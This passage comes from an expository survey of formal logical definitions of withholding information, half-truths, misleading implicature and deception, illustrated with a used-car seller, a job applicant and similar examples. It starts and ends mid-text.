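Because of this operator, WI also fails to cover a common way of withholding information. A seller could give the buyer a hundred pages of measurements that together imply the gearbox is failing. Since communicating a message in BIC also communicates everything that follows from it, she has told him that the gearbox is failing. WI is then false, even if she chose the hundred pages because she knew he would never work it out.

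In the other direction, withholding spreads easily. If a speaker withholds σ and believes λ, she also withholds λ ∧ σ:

- She can't have communicated λ ∧ σ, because she would then have communicated σ.
- She believes λ ∧ σ, because she believes both parts.
- She intends the hearer not to believe λ ∧ σ, because he can't believe it without believing σ.

A witness who keeps back one fact therefore withholds the whole truth, however much else she says. This consequence is reasonable and fits the oath witnesses take in court.

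In a finite model, even a speaker who withholds as much as possible communicates every sentence that is true at all states. The more states her communication arrows reach, the less she communicates, because a sentence has to be true at all of them. In the extended car model, the quietest possible seller has communication arrows from every state to all eight states. She communicates neither s nor ¬s, since each is false at some state. But at all eight states she knows whether the car is sound, so B_a s ∨ B_a ¬s is true everywhere, and she counts as communicating that she knows. She also counts as communicating that the buyer believes a car with a new engine must be sound.

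Whoever builds the model can keep her quiet about these things only by adding states where they are false. This works for anything that happens to be true throughout the model, but not for logical truths, which are true at every state anyone could add.

### The robber and the employer

Suppose a robber breaks into a house and demands to know where the valuables are. The owner knows, says nothing, and intends the robber not to find out. WI is true of the owner just as it is of the job applicant, but few people would call the owner dishonest.

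Sakama and colleagues take this case as a reason not to treat all withholding as immoral. Following Carson, they consider it immoral when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation that the speaker will provide the information. They concede that BIC can't express any of these. The formula still works as a description of keeping something back, but it is too broad to define a kind of dishonesty, which is how their paper presents it. Heidenreich judges the stronger version complete, but checks only for a non-statement, an addressee, the right belief and an intention to deceive, not for whether the speaker owed anyone the information.

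BIC can in fact express one kind of expectation. The formula B_b(σ → C_ab σ) means that the hearer believes the speaker would tell him σ if it were true. If he also notices that she hasn't told him, so that B_b ¬C_ab σ is true, he concludes that σ is false:

B_b(σ → C_ab σ) ∧ B_b ¬C_ab σ → B_b ¬σ.

An employer who assumes that applicants mention their convictions will reason like this, and an applicant may count on it. Sakama and colleagues define withholding information σ with such an objective φ. The speaker must withhold σ from the hearer (WI_ab(σ)) and intend him to believe φ. She must not believe that he already believes φ, and she must believe that he will believe φ if he doesn't believe σ (B_a(¬B_b σ → B_b φ)). In the applicant's case, σ is r and φ is ¬r.

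But predicting that someone will tell you something doesn't entitle you to be told. The robber may also be sure that a frightened owner would tell him about any valuables in the house. If his expectation were enough to create a duty, he could oblige the owner to tell him just by being confident.

### Silence under a protocol

One repair applies when both sides know a protocol that gives silence a meaning. Van Ditmarsch's example is the muddy children puzzle. In a version with two children, the girl has mud on her forehead and the boy does not. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, and asks any child who knows that he or she is muddy to step forward.

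The girl sees that the boy is clean, so she knows she is the muddy one, but she stays where she is. The boy reasons that if he were clean, she would have known she was muddy and stepped forward. He wrongly concludes that he is muddy too.

Under this protocol, staying put means "I do not know that I am muddy". The girl believes that she is muddy, and by introspection she believes that she believes it. She therefore believes that the message she conveys by staying put is false, which is van Ditmarsch's condition for a lie.

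One can add such a protocol to BIC as an assumption about a particular sentence σ:

¬C_ab σ → C_ab ¬σ.

This fits Sakama and colleagues' reading of C_ab, which covers any method of informing someone, with or without words. For the girl, σ is "I know that I am muddy". If she withholds σ, she now communicates ¬σ while believing σ. Under the stronger formula for withholding, she also intends the boy to believe ¬σ, so she meets all the conditions of LIE_ab(¬σ). Under the protocol, then, withholding σ in the stronger sense is equivalent to lying that ¬σ.

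A court applied the same idea in *People v. Meza* (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses. A prospective juror in California kept silent and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury. Similarly, if a job application tells people to leave a box blank if they have no convictions, an applicant with a conviction who leaves it blank has lied.

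Silence under a protocol can also be honest. *Lying by Omission*, a set of experimental studies, gives the example of a "warrant canary". An internet provider regularly publishes a notice that it has received no secret government order. When it receives one, it stops publishing the notice, and anyone paying attention can tell that an order has arrived. The provider believes what its silence conveys, so the silence is honest, and publishing the notice again would be a lie.

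Most conversations have no protocol this clear. *Logical Interpretation of Omission in Implicature* (Garcés Báez and López López, 2019) studies the wider range of inferences people draw from intentional silence. Without a shared rule, a hearer may draw such an inference even though the speaker didn't know her silence would convey anything. The protocol repair also doesn't explain what is wrong with withholding as such, because it turns withholding into lying.

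### A chance, a duty and a deadline

The other repair keeps silence as silence, but adds time and duty. It requires formulas that are true or false at a moment in a run, which is a sequence of moments showing how events unfold. At the start of a run, one can write "a had the chance and the duty to tell b that σ, and never did" as

F(B_a σ ∧ ch_ab ∧ O C_ab σ) ∧ G ¬C_ab σ.

- F φ means that φ is true now or at some later moment. The three conditions in brackets must all be true at the same moment, so it isn't enough that she had a chance on Monday and a duty on Friday.
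- B_a σ means that a believes σ at that moment. This excludes a seller who discovers a fault only after she has lost touch with the buyer.
- ch_ab is an atom meaning "a is able to tell b something now". It excludes an applicant whose interview never took place.
- O C_ab σ means that a ought to communicate σ to b. Heidenreich explains O φ as "it ought to be that φ", or that φ would be true if things were as they should be.
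- G ¬C_ab σ means that a does not communicate σ now or at any later moment.

The word "never" causes a problem, as the next run shows. The seller knows all along that the car is not sound, so σ is ¬s. Assume she has a duty to say so once the buyer asks about faults. The atom d means "the sale has closed" and remains true once the buyer has paid.

| Moment | Event | ch_ab | O C_ab ¬s | C_ab ¬s | d |
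|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The seller places an advertisement | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | The buyer visits and asks about faults | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | The buyer pays | true | true | false | true |
| 3 | The seller phones him and admits the fault | true | true | true | true |

The first half of the formula is true at moment 0, because all three conditions hold at moment 1. But the seller phones the buyer and tells him at moment 3, so G ¬C_ab ¬s is false, and so is the whole formula. The formula therefore doesn't count her as withholding information, even though she already has his money when she calls. While a run is still going on, nobody can confirm that the formula is true, because she might still tell him.

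A deadline solves both problems:

F(B_a σ ∧ ch_ab ∧ O C_ab σ ∧ ¬d) ∧ (¬C_ab σ U d).

Here φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", means that ψ is true at some moment and φ is true at every moment before that. The seller must have had the chance and the duty to speak before the sale closed, and said nothing until then. This is true in the run above, and one can already tell at moment 2.

Neither temporal formula mentions intention, so both can be true of a seller who forgot. They can therefore define a breach of duty, but not dishonesty. Adding I_a ¬B_b σ inside the brackets requires that she kept quiet to stop the buyer from finding out. WI_ab(σ) is then true at a moment when she had this intention as well as a chance and a duty to speak.

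According to Sakama and colleagues, Firozabadi and colleagues define fraud as violating an obligation and deceiving another agent into believing that the obligation has been fulfilled. Silence alone would not be fraud under this definition, but silence followed by "I've told you everything I know about the car" could be.

The temporal formulas distinguish the robber's victim from the seller because the victim never has a duty to speak. This works only because someone has marked that duty, O C_ab σ, as false throughout the victim's run and true at certain moments in the seller's. For the job applicant, whether the duty holds may depend on the law, the type of job and what the employer asked. She and the employer could disagree about it even if they agreed on every other truth value in the model.

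## True statements that mislead

A seller can hide a fault by saying something true that leads the buyer to think there is no fault. She believes what she says, so she is not lying by the usual definition. A formula for this kind of dishonesty therefore has to include both her statement and the false conclusion the buyer draws from it.

### The half-truth formula

Sakama and colleagues call such a statement a half-truth. In their example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has a permanent position at a company. This is true, but the company is nearly bankrupt, so he does not expect a stable income. He hopes that Mary will conclude that his income is secure. If σ is the sentence he says and δ is the one he wants her to infer, the definition is

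A half-truth can be defined as HT_ab(σ, δ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ. Speaker a tells hearer b σ, which a believes, and intends b to believe it. The speaker also intends b to believe δ, which a believes is false. The speaker believes that b takes σ to imply δ, does not believe that b already believes δ, and does not tell b that δ is false.

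| Part of the formula | In John's case |
|---|---|
| C_ab σ | He tells Mary that he has a permanent position. |
| B_a σ | He believes that he has one. |
| I_a B_b σ | He intends her to believe it. |
| ¬B_a B_b δ | He does not think she already believes that his income will be stable. |
| B_a B_b(σ → δ) | He thinks she believes that if he has a permanent position, his income will be stable. |
| B_a ¬δ | He believes that his income will not be stable. |
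| ¬C_ab ¬δ | He does not tell her that. |
| I_a B_b δ | He intends her to believe that it will be stable. |

The first three parts of the half-truth formula are BIC's definition of intentional sincere communication, so every half-truth is also a sincere statement. John's further aim, that Mary should decide to marry him, appears only in a longer version of the formula. Neither version requires Mary to draw the false conclusion, but deception by truth-telling would require it.

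Sakama and colleagues prove how half-truths relate to the other kinds of dishonesty:

- A half-truth σ is not a lie about σ, because the speaker would have to believe both σ and ¬σ.
- It is not bullshit about σ either, because a bullshitter does not believe σ.
- It always withholds ¬δ. The speaker believes ¬δ and does not communicate it. She also intends the hearer to believe δ, and therefore not to believe ¬δ.

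A half-truth even meets the stronger condition for withholding, in which the speaker wants the hearer to believe the opposite of what the speaker believes. This makes it hard to accept Sakama and colleagues' advice that agents should never lie, bullshit or withhold information if a half-truth would achieve the same objective. Their reason is that a half-truth at least communicates something the speaker believes. But John's half-truth about his job is meant to give Mary a false belief about his income, whereas if he had said nothing about his job, she might have no opinion about his income.

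In BIC, a speaker cannot tell a half-truth by accident, because HT_ab(σ, δ) implies that the speaker believes HT_ab(σ, δ). If John did not know about the company's troubles, he would just be mistaken.

The car seller tells a half-truth at w1 if she says "the engine is new" (g) to make the buyer believe that the car is sound (s). The original car model already makes the belief parts of the formula true at w1, but the other parts need intention and communication arrows. We add two states, v1 and v2, with the same facts as w1 and w2, and the buyer's arrows from both lead only to v2. The seller's intention arrow from w1 leads to v1, where the buyer believes g and s. Her communication arrows from each of w1 and v1 lead to both w1 and w2. The engine is new in both states, but the car is sound only at w2, so she communicates g but neither s nor ¬s. This makes HT_ab(g, s) true at w1.

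### A formula without intentions

Announcement logic can describe what her statement does to the buyer without any intention arrows:

B_a g ∧ B_a ¬s ∧ ¬B_b s ∧ [truth_a g]B_b s.

The seller believes that the engine is new and that the car is not sound. The buyer does not yet believe that the car is sound, but he comes to believe it after she truthfully says that the engine is new. Her statement removes his arrows to w3 and w4, where she does not believe g, and leaves only the arrow to w2. The car is sound at w2, so the whole formula is true at w1.

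The reduction axioms turn the last part into a statement about what the buyer believes beforehand. Since B_a g is true, [truth_a g]B_b s is equivalent to

B_b(B_a g → s),

The buyer already believes that if the seller believes the engine is new, the car is sound. This belief is false at w1, where the seller believes the engine is new but the car is not sound. The seller takes advantage of this mistake. Whenever a misleading truth fits this pattern, a hearer who ends up with the false belief δ must already have had the false belief B_a σ → δ.

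The trouble with this formula is that an honest seller can meet it too. Suppose she wants to warn the buyer and says "the car is not sound". He loses his arrows to w2 and w3 and is left with w4, where the engine is old. He now correctly believes that the car is not sound, but he also believes that the engine is old, which is false. The matching formula is true at w1:

B_a ¬s ∧ B_a g ∧ ¬B_b ¬g ∧ [truth_a ¬s]B_b ¬g.

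Both false conclusions come from the same prejudice, since g → s is equivalent to ¬s → ¬g. The frank seller has told the buyer what he most needs to know, but the formula does not distinguish her from the seller who hides the fault.

HT can distinguish them, because the frank seller does not intend the buyer to think the engine is old. But this depends on where her intention arrows lead. If the buyer still has his prejudice at every state they reach, he believes both ¬s and ¬s → ¬g there, and therefore ¬g. I_a B_b ¬g is then true, and the warning counts as a half-truth. For it not to count as one, her arrows have to lead to a state where the buyer knows that the car is not sound and has no opinion about the engine. She may know that her warning will not bring about such a state.

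Economists have a way to compare statements that does not mention intentions. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message deceptive if another available message would have left the hearer's beliefs nearer the truth. More exactly, let μ(· | m) be the probabilities the hearer assigns to the possible states after message m. If the actual state is θ, then m is deceptive when there is a message n with μ(θ | n) > 0 such that

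μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p)ρ,

where p is less than 1 and ρ gives θ no probability at all. The beliefs after m are then a mixture of the beliefs after n and beliefs that are completely wrong.

The original buyer gives w1 a probability of zero. If no message can change that, nothing the seller tells him is deceptive in this sense. Suppose instead that he gives w1 a probability of 4% and each of the other states 32%. The next table shows his beliefs after each statement if he accepts it as true.

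| What the seller says | Probability of w1 | Probability that the car is sound | Probability that the engine is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4% | 64% | 36% |
| "The engine is new" | 11% | 89% | 100% |
| "The car is not sound" | 11% | 0% | 11% |
| "The engine is new and the car is not sound" | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last statement is what Sobel calls the whole truth, because it describes only the actual state. Both shorter statements are deceptive compared with it, so the frank seller is deceptive under this definition too.

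Sobel's notion of damage does distinguish the warning from "the engine is new". A message is damaging if another available message would have led the hearer to a better decision. If the buyer cares only whether the car is sound, the warning leads him to the right decision, while "the engine is new" may lead him to buy a bad car. But someone has to specify what the buyer wants, because the warning could be damaging too if he were buying the car for its engine.

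### "Some" and "not all"

In the half-truths so far, the hearer draws a conclusion from the fact he has been told, but he can also draw one from the speaker's choice of words. Suppose all the dashboard warning lights come on, but when the buyer asks about them, the seller says that some of them do. The buyer will probably take this to mean that not all of them do, so the seller's statement is true but misleading.

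The meaning a speaker conveys in this way, beyond the literal content of her sentence, is called an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* lists "misleading without lying" among the uses of implicature.

Sakama and Inoue (2015), in *Abduction and Conversational Implicature*, formalize this inference. Let φ be the sentence the speaker utters and ψ a stronger one, such as "all of the warning lights come on". CK means that something is common knowledge, so that both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. With a as the speaker and b as the hearer, b infers that a believes ¬ψ if

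B_b B_a φ ∧ CK(ψ → φ) ∧ ¬B_b B_a ψ.

The buyer thinks the seller believes what she said. Both know that if all the lights come on, some do. He does not believe that she believes they all do, so he infers that she believes that not all of them do. To conclude that not all the lights come on, he must also assume that she is right about them.

Sakama and Inoue also formalize the opposite inference, in which the hearer concludes that the speaker believes the stronger sentence ψ. He can make this inference if he does not rule out that she believes ψ. If he has no idea whether she does, he can make either inference. In their example, a boy tells his mother that he could not solve one question in an exam. His mother may think he failed at only one, or suspect that he failed at more. Sakama and Inoue leave this choice to the hearer, so their formulas do not predict which false belief a statement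 will cause.

The half-truth formula cannot describe the warning lights. For φ to be a half-truth leading to ¬ψ, the speaker must think that the hearer believes φ → ¬ψ. She also thinks he believes ψ → φ, since this is common knowledge. Together these two conditionals imply ¬ψ, because if ψ were true, φ would be true and then ψ would be false. So she must think that he already believes ¬ψ, which the fourth part of HT rules out.

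More generally, HT_ab(σ, δ) is impossible whenever ¬δ logically implies σ, because σ → δ is then equivalent to δ. Every sentence implies a logical truth, so no logical truth can meet Sakama and colleagues' definition of a half-truth, contrary to their claim that one can.

To include implicature, the formula has to mention what the speaker says and what she leaves out. One can replace B_a B_b(σ → δ) with

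B_a B_b((C_ab σ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ) → δ).

The speaker now thinks the hearer believes that if the speaker says σ and does not say ¬δ, then δ is true. In the warning-light example, σ is "some come on" and δ is "not all come on". In the next table, the buyer considers u1, u2 and u3 possible, and u4 is the actual state.

| State | Lights that come on | The seller says | σ → δ | (C_ab σ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ) → δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
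| u1 | none | "none" | true | true |
| u2 | some but not all | "some" | true | true |
| u3 | all | "all" | false | true |
| u4 (actual) | all | "some" | false | false |

The buyer does not believe σ → δ, because it is false at u3. He believes the new conditional, because he expects the seller to say "all" if all the lights come on. When she says "some", only u2 fits his expectations, and he wrongly concludes that not all the lights come on. The announcement formula does not capture this, because at u3 the seller also believes that some lights come on, so hearing "some" would not remove the buyer's arrow to that state.

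A simpler conditional, C_ab σ → δ, would be false at u3. Anyone who communicates "all" in BIC also communicates "some", because "some" follows from "all", so C_ab σ is true at u3 while δ is false. The extra clause ¬C_ab ¬δ, already one of the eight parts of HT, solves this problem.

The new version still covers John and Mary as long as John thinks Mary trusts what he says about his job. If she believes C_ab σ → σ and σ → δ, she also believes the new conditional. The proofs that a half-truth is neither a lie nor bullshit about σ, and that it withholds ¬δ, do not use the part that has changed. One has to read the formula as describing what the hearer believes before taking in the message, because a hearer who has noticed what the speaker said and left out already believes δ.

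Distrust does not always protect a hearer from this kind of inference. In an example from Sakama and Inoue, a speaker says "I have one million dollars" to a hearer who thinks she is lying. If he thinks she believes she has less, he also thinks she believes she does not have more. Similarly, if the seller says that some of the lights come on and the buyer thinks this is a lie and that none do, the buyer still believes that not all of them do.

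### Conclusions that more information would undo

Mary's belief that a permanent position brings a stable income is probably a rule of thumb. If John added that his company had just lost its biggest customer, she would reconsider. But the formula σ → δ allows no exceptions, so if she believes it, she also believes (σ ∧ λ) → δ for any λ.

Sakama and colleagues say that if λ and σ are both half-truths leading to δ, then λ ∧ σ need not be one, because the hearer may not infer δ from the two together. That is a sensible thing to want, but under their formula the conjunction is always a half-truth too. The speaker is sincere about λ ∧ σ if she is sincere about both parts, the hearer believes (λ ∧ σ) → δ if he believes either λ → δ or σ → δ, and the rest of the formula does not change.

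Caminada uses the word "deception" for giving someone correct information from which they will probably draw a wrong conclusion. For example, someone who wants a friend to visit might say that the newspaper predicts good weather for the weekend. The newspaper does predict this, but its forecasts are notoriously unreliable, and the far more reliable television news predicts rain. In another example, people who hear that Tweety is a bird, but not that Tweety is a penguin, will conclude that Tweety can fly.

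Caminada argues that misleading someone with true statements depends on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can make a person withdraw a conclusion. In classical logic, he says, missing information leads only to missing conclusions, not false ones. That is right for a hearer who starts with true beliefs. The car buyer reaches a false conclusion by classical logic, but only because he already believed, falsely, that a car with a new engine must be sound.

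Caminada takes a further example from the dispute about the bank close to bankruptcy. Suppose Bob wants Alex to stop believing that the bank is in danger. Bob truthfully tells him that a minister has promised to save it, but leaves out that the state cannot afford to. Alex has no answer to this argument, so he gives up his belief. If Bob then told him about the state's finances, Alex would again believe that the bank is in danger.

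The ranked states used for hearers who revise their beliefs can represent such reasoning. Let B_b(δ | σ) mean that δ is true at the most plausible states where σ is true. If the buyer again ranks w1 last, B_b(s | g) is true, because w2 is the most plausible state where the engine is new. B_b(s | g ∧ ¬s) is false, so he would not infer that the car is sound if he heard the whole truth.

Replacing B_a B_b(σ → δ) with B_a B_b(δ | σ) makes Sakama and colleagues' claim about conjunctions correct, because a hearer can then infer δ from λ and from σ separately without inferring it from both together. The change also avoids an odd result of using →, where a buyer who is convinced that the engine is old automatically believes g → s, even if he would suspect a trick on hearing that it is new. For implicatures, the corresponding condition is B_a B_b(δ | C_ab σ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ).

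Icard uses ranked states to analyse how Smullyan's brother misled him on April Fools' Day. Let D be the announcement that he would deceive Smullyan, d⁺ "he deceives him by doing something" and d⁻ "he deceives him by not doing something". Smullyan took D to mean that only an action would deceive him. Icard writes this default as

[⇑D]B(d⁺ ∧ ¬d⁻),

where ⇑D means that Smullyan moves the states where D is true to the top of his ranking. In Icard's analysis d⁺ and d⁻ were both true. The announcement itself was an action that gave Smullyan a false belief, and his brother's later inaction deceived him again.

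The ranking does not explain why Smullyan made this assumption. Icard starts with four equally plausible states, one for each combination of d⁺ and d⁻. D is true at three of them, so moving these to the top would leave Smullyan undecided about how his brother would deceive him. Icard gets the false belief by having Smullyan revise directly with d⁺ ∧ ¬d⁻, which is already Smullyan's interpretation of the announcement. To derive the default from D, one would have to rank deception by action alone above the other two states where D is true from the start.

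Icard also describes speakers who arouse suspicion about a true statement so that the hearer will reject it, as Augustine's second speaker does. HT does not cover them, because it requires the speaker to intend the hearer to believe what she says. Under BIC, such a speaker is sincere.

### Whether people call it lying

According to Icard, most authors do not count false implicatures as lies, because the speaker believes the literal meaning of her sentence. Others do, and Icard suggests experiments to help decide whether misleading defaults are lies too.

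This disagreement is about whether a speaker who tells a half-truth counts as communicating δ. HT_ab(σ, δ) excludes a lie about σ but not a lie about δ. It already contains B_a ¬δ and I_a B_b δ, two of the three parts of LIE_ab(δ), so the speaker is also lying about δ exactly when the third part, C_ab δ, holds. BIC allows C_ab δ to hold here, because C_ab covers any method of informing someone.

Some experiments suggest that people often see what a speaker implies as something she has told them. In a typical case, Sally has to explain an empty cigarette packet. She says that her friend Evelyn was there yesterday and is a smoker. Both statements are true, but they falsely suggest that the packet is Evelyn's. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer presented 400 participants with fourteen short stories in which speakers implied something they believed to be false. Participants judged the speaker to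 be lying in ten of them. The more they thought a speaker had committed herself to what she implied, the more they considered her statement a lie.

Other studies had found people less willing to call false implicatures lies. Wiegmann (2023) tested one possible reason with 222 native English speakers. Participants were significantly more likely to call a deceptive implicature a lie when the description stated both what the speaker implied and that she intended to deceive. Some people in the earlier studies may therefore have missed the implied message or been unsure that the speaker meant it. But stating the implied content could also make it seem more like something the speaker had said.

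The type of implicature may also matter. *Some* suggests *not all* in most contexts, whereas Sally's answer suggests something about the packet only because of the question. Linguists call the first type generalized and the second particularized. *Against PCI-GCI uniformity* studied German and Mandarin Chinese speakers and found that they treated false generalized implicatures like lies and false particularized ones like nonverbal deceptive actions.

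On these findings, the seller who says "some" of the warning lights come on is closer to lying than the one who says the engine is new. How to classify the second seller also depends on the conversation. If the buyer has just asked whether the car is sound, "the engine is new" sounds like a yes, and one could reasonably say she is communicating s. If she merely mentions the engine, the buyer reaches his conclusion through his own prejudice, and C_ab s is harder to defend.

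The last table compares the verdicts on the two true statements at w1. The seller who says that the engine is new intends the buyer to believe that the car is sound, while the frank seller intends him to believe only that it is unsound.

| Definition | "The engine is new" | "The car is not sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Van Ditmarsch's truthful announcement, lie and bluff | truthful | truthful |
| Caminada's lie and bullshit | neither | neither |
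| Caminada's deception | yes | yes, because the buyer wrongly infers that the engine is old |
| LIE or BS about the spoken sentence | neither | neither |
| LIE about the inferred sentence | only if she also counts as communicating that the car is sound | no |
| WI | yes, she withholds that the car is not sound | no, unless she intends him not to learn that the engine is new |
| HT | yes | no, unless her intention arrows include the side effect |
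| HT with the amended part | yes, if she thinks he trusts her about the engine | no, with the same exception |
| Announcement formula | misleading | misleading |
| Sobel's deception | yes, if he would believe the whole truth | yes, if he would believe the whole truth |
| Sobel's damage | yes, if he buys the car because of it | no, if he cares only whether the car is sound |

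## Deception as a false belief that the speaker causes

A seller can tell a half-truth without the buyer drawing the false conclusion, but she can't deceive him without giving him a false belief. Mahon, whom Sakama and colleagues quote, calls "deceive" an achievement verb, so if the buyer ends up with no false belief, she has only tried to deceive him. A formula for deception therefore has to include both his false belief and the condition that something she did caused it.

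### A false belief from somewhere else

O'Neill defines deception as

I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ B_b σ.

Under one definition, speaker a deceives hearer b if a intends b to believe σ, a believes that σ is false, and b believes σ. In the extended car model, this is true at w1′ when σ is "the car is sound" (s). The seller also says there that the car is sound, but all three conditions would still hold if she said nothing about it and the buyer got his belief elsewhere, for example from a careless mechanic. Sakama and colleagues find it odd that a deceives b under this definition whatever a does.

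The formula has another fault, which they don't mention. It requires a to believe that σ is false but doesn't require σ to be false. When Sartre's prisoner sends the guards to the cemetery and they believe him, all three parts of the formula are true, even though the guards now have a true belief about where his comrade is. Adding ¬σ would fix this, but several later definitions also omit it.

### Bringing a belief about

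Firozabadi and colleagues had already used an operator that connects the hearer's belief to the speaker. E_a φ means "a brings it about that φ", and Heidenreich explains it as a being the decisive factor in φ becoming true. They give two formulas for deception:

- ¬B_a σ ∧ E_a B_b σ
- B_a ¬σ ∧ E_a B_b σ

The first formula already covers every case the second does, because a speaker who believes ¬σ does not believe σ. If the buyer relies entirely on his mechanic, the seller has not brought about the buyer's belief, and both formulas are false. Neither formula includes intention. Firozabadi and colleagues also call an agent deceptive if it tries to deceive and fails, and for that case they replace E_a with H_a, the operator for attempts. Sakama and colleagues call this attempted deception and keep it separate from deception.

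Sakama and colleagues also object that these formulas leave out how a brings the belief about. A later formula by Firozabadi and Jones includes this: ¬B_a σ ∧ E_a(Δ, B_b σ). It says that a does not believe σ but makes b believe it by bringing about Δ, the delivery of a document or a message. Firozabadi and Jones offer this as a definition of lying, which Sakama and colleagues reject, partly because a lie need not succeed. The formula works better as a definition of deception, which does have to succeed.

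E_a does not fit a hearer who already has the false belief, since nobody can make him start believing it. But a speaker can keep him from giving it up. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan therefore distinguished eight forms of deception, according to what happens to the hearer's beliefs and whether the deceiver acts (commission) or fails to act (omission). Sakama and Caminada expressed all eight in a logic of action and belief that goes back to Ingmar Pörn. In Heidenreich's rendering, their formulas use a second operator, F_a φ, for "a lets φ continue to hold". In the next table, the seller always believes that the car is not sound.

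| Effect on the buyer | Formula | She says "the car is sound" | She does not say that it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| He starts to believe s | E_a B_b s | He takes her word for it | He expects sellers to admit faults, and she admits none |
| He goes on believing s | F_a B_b s | He was having doubts, and she reassures him | She does not correct his mechanic's mistake |
| He stops believing ¬s | E_a ¬B_b ¬s | He had heard that the car was bad and is now unsure | He had heard a rumour, and her silence makes him doubt it |
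| He does not come to believe ¬s | F_a ¬B_b ¬s | He was going to have the car inspected and now doesn't bother | She leaves the inspection report in a drawer |

Each form comes with or without the intention I_a B_b s. Heidenreich writes the forms as conditionals, for example (B_a ¬s ∧ C_ab s) → E_a B_b s. Read as an ordinary conditional, this formula is true of any seller who says nothing, so the arrow must mean "and thereby".

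The last two effects are not deception in the usual sense, because they can leave the buyer with no opinion about the car rather than a false one. It is also hard to limit which omissions count as deception, because a neighbour who happens to know about the fault doesn't mention it either. Whether the neighbour "lets" the buyer go on believing s depends on whether the neighbour had a chance to speak, and using the operator F_a assumes that he did.

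Icard offers another formula for deception by omission, applied to the story of Smullyan and his brother. Smullyan is deceived about ψ if ψ ∧ B¬ψ is true, which requires his belief to be false but does not mention a deceiver. He is deceived by commission if he is in this state after some announcement, and by omission if there is no announcement after which he is in it. But the second condition does not require a false belief. If ψ is a false statement about some fact, ψ ∧ B¬ψ cannot be true after any announcement, because announcements don't change facts. Under Icard's formula, Smullyan is therefore deceived by omission about every such falsehood, even if he has no false beliefs.

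### What the survey asked for

Heidenreich's criteria for deception, unlike those for lying, require success but not a statement. The hearer must end up with the belief, and the deceiver must have provided some evidence for it. An estate agent can provide such evidence by dressing like an expert. But if the customer thinks the agent is an expert only because a friend said so, the agent has not deceived him, even if the agent dressed to mislead him.

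None of the six sets of definitions that Heidenreich reviewed in 2016 meets every criterion. Besides those above, the six sets include one by Georg Meggle, a later one by Jones and Firozabadi, and an early version of the half-truth formula.

| Definition | Heidenreich's objection |
|---|---|
| Firozabadi and colleagues (1998) | no intention and no evidence, and the versions with H_a do not require success |
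| Meggle (2000) | requires a statement |
| Jones and Firozabadi (2001) | no intention |
| O'Neill (2003) | no evidence |
| Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010) | no success, and requires a statement that the speaker believes |
| Sakama and Caminada (2010) | no evidence |

Heidenreich considers the definitions by Meggle, by Jones and Firozabadi, and by Sakama and Caminada the most suitable, because each fails only one criterion. O'Neill's definition also fails only one, according to the survey itself.

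The survey is also too generous to Meggle, whose formula is

I_a B_b δ ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ C_ab σ ∧ B_a(C_ab σ → B_b δ) ∧ (C_ab σ → B_b δ).

Heidenreich takes the last part to mean that telling b σ causes b to believe δ. But → is not causal, and C_ab σ → B_b δ is true whenever b believes δ, whatever the reason. In BIC, a speaker who communicates σ believes that she does, so the formula is equivalent to O'Neill's definition for δ with two additions, C_ab σ and B_a B_b δ. Suppose the mechanic has convinced the buyer that the car is sound, and the seller knows this and is glad of it. If she now remarks that it looks like rain, then by this formula she has deceived him about the car.

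Jones and Firozabadi have a similar problem. In their definition, a makes b believe that a has brought about some evidence m, such as a stamped inspection certificate:

¬B_a σ ∧ E_a B_b E_a m ∧ (((E_a m ⇒_t Oσ) ∧ B_b E_a m) → B_b σ).

The part with ⇒_t means that in an institution t, here the used-car trade, producing m counts as making it the case that σ ought to be true. The formula does not require producing m to count this way. If the certificate is worthless in the trade, the condition before the last arrow is false, and the whole formula can be true even of a buyer who dismisses the certificate. Heidenreich's criteria also do not require the hearer's belief to be false, so a definition that met them all could still count Sartre's prisoner as deceiving the guards.

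### A lie with a consequence

Sakama and colleagues suggest adding a causal connective to BIC. φ ⇒ ψ means that ψ is a consequence of φ, and it can be true only if φ and ψ both are. Each kind of dishonesty that includes an intention then has a successful version:

| Deception by | Formula |
|---|---|
| lying | LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ |
| intentional bullshit | (BS_ab(σ) ∧ I_a B_b σ) ⇒ B_b σ |
| withholding information | WI_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b ¬σ |
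| half-truth | HT_ab(σ, δ) ⇒ B_b δ |

The silent seller no longer counts as deceiving by lying, because she has not lied, but Sartre's prisoner still counts, because the formula for lying does not contain ¬σ.

Sakama and colleagues deliberately leave open what the hearer believed beforehand. The lie contributes to his acquiring the belief in σ if he lacked it, and to his keeping it if he already had it. They don't point out that half-truths are an exception. HT requires that the speaker not believe that the hearer already believes δ. If the seller knows that the buyer thinks the car is sound, and says "the engine is new" to keep him thinking so, she does not deceive him by a half-truth.

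The formula for withholding does not quite match their explanation of success, that the hearer's beliefs come to conform to the speaker's intention. WI only requires the speaker to intend that the hearer not believe σ, while the formula requires him to believe ¬σ. Suppose a job applicant stays silent about her criminal record because she wants to leave the employer in doubt. By the formula, she deceives him if her silence convinces him that she has no record, which she did not intend, but not if he stays in doubt, as she intended.

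The hardest case is a buyer who trusts his mechanic and would believe the car is sound whatever the seller said. According to Sakama and colleagues, φ ⇒ ψ is true at a state if ψ is true at every selected state where φ is true. This test covers only states where the seller lies. The buyer believes the car is sound at all of them, so the seller counts as deceiving him, unless whoever selects the states excludes this case.

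One could also require that the buyer would not have believed s without the seller's lie. That gives the right answer about the mechanic's customer, but it fails if the seller's business partner was standing by to tell the same lie. The buyer would then have believed the partner if the seller had not lied, but the seller still deceived him, because he heard the lie from her.

### Before and after an announcement

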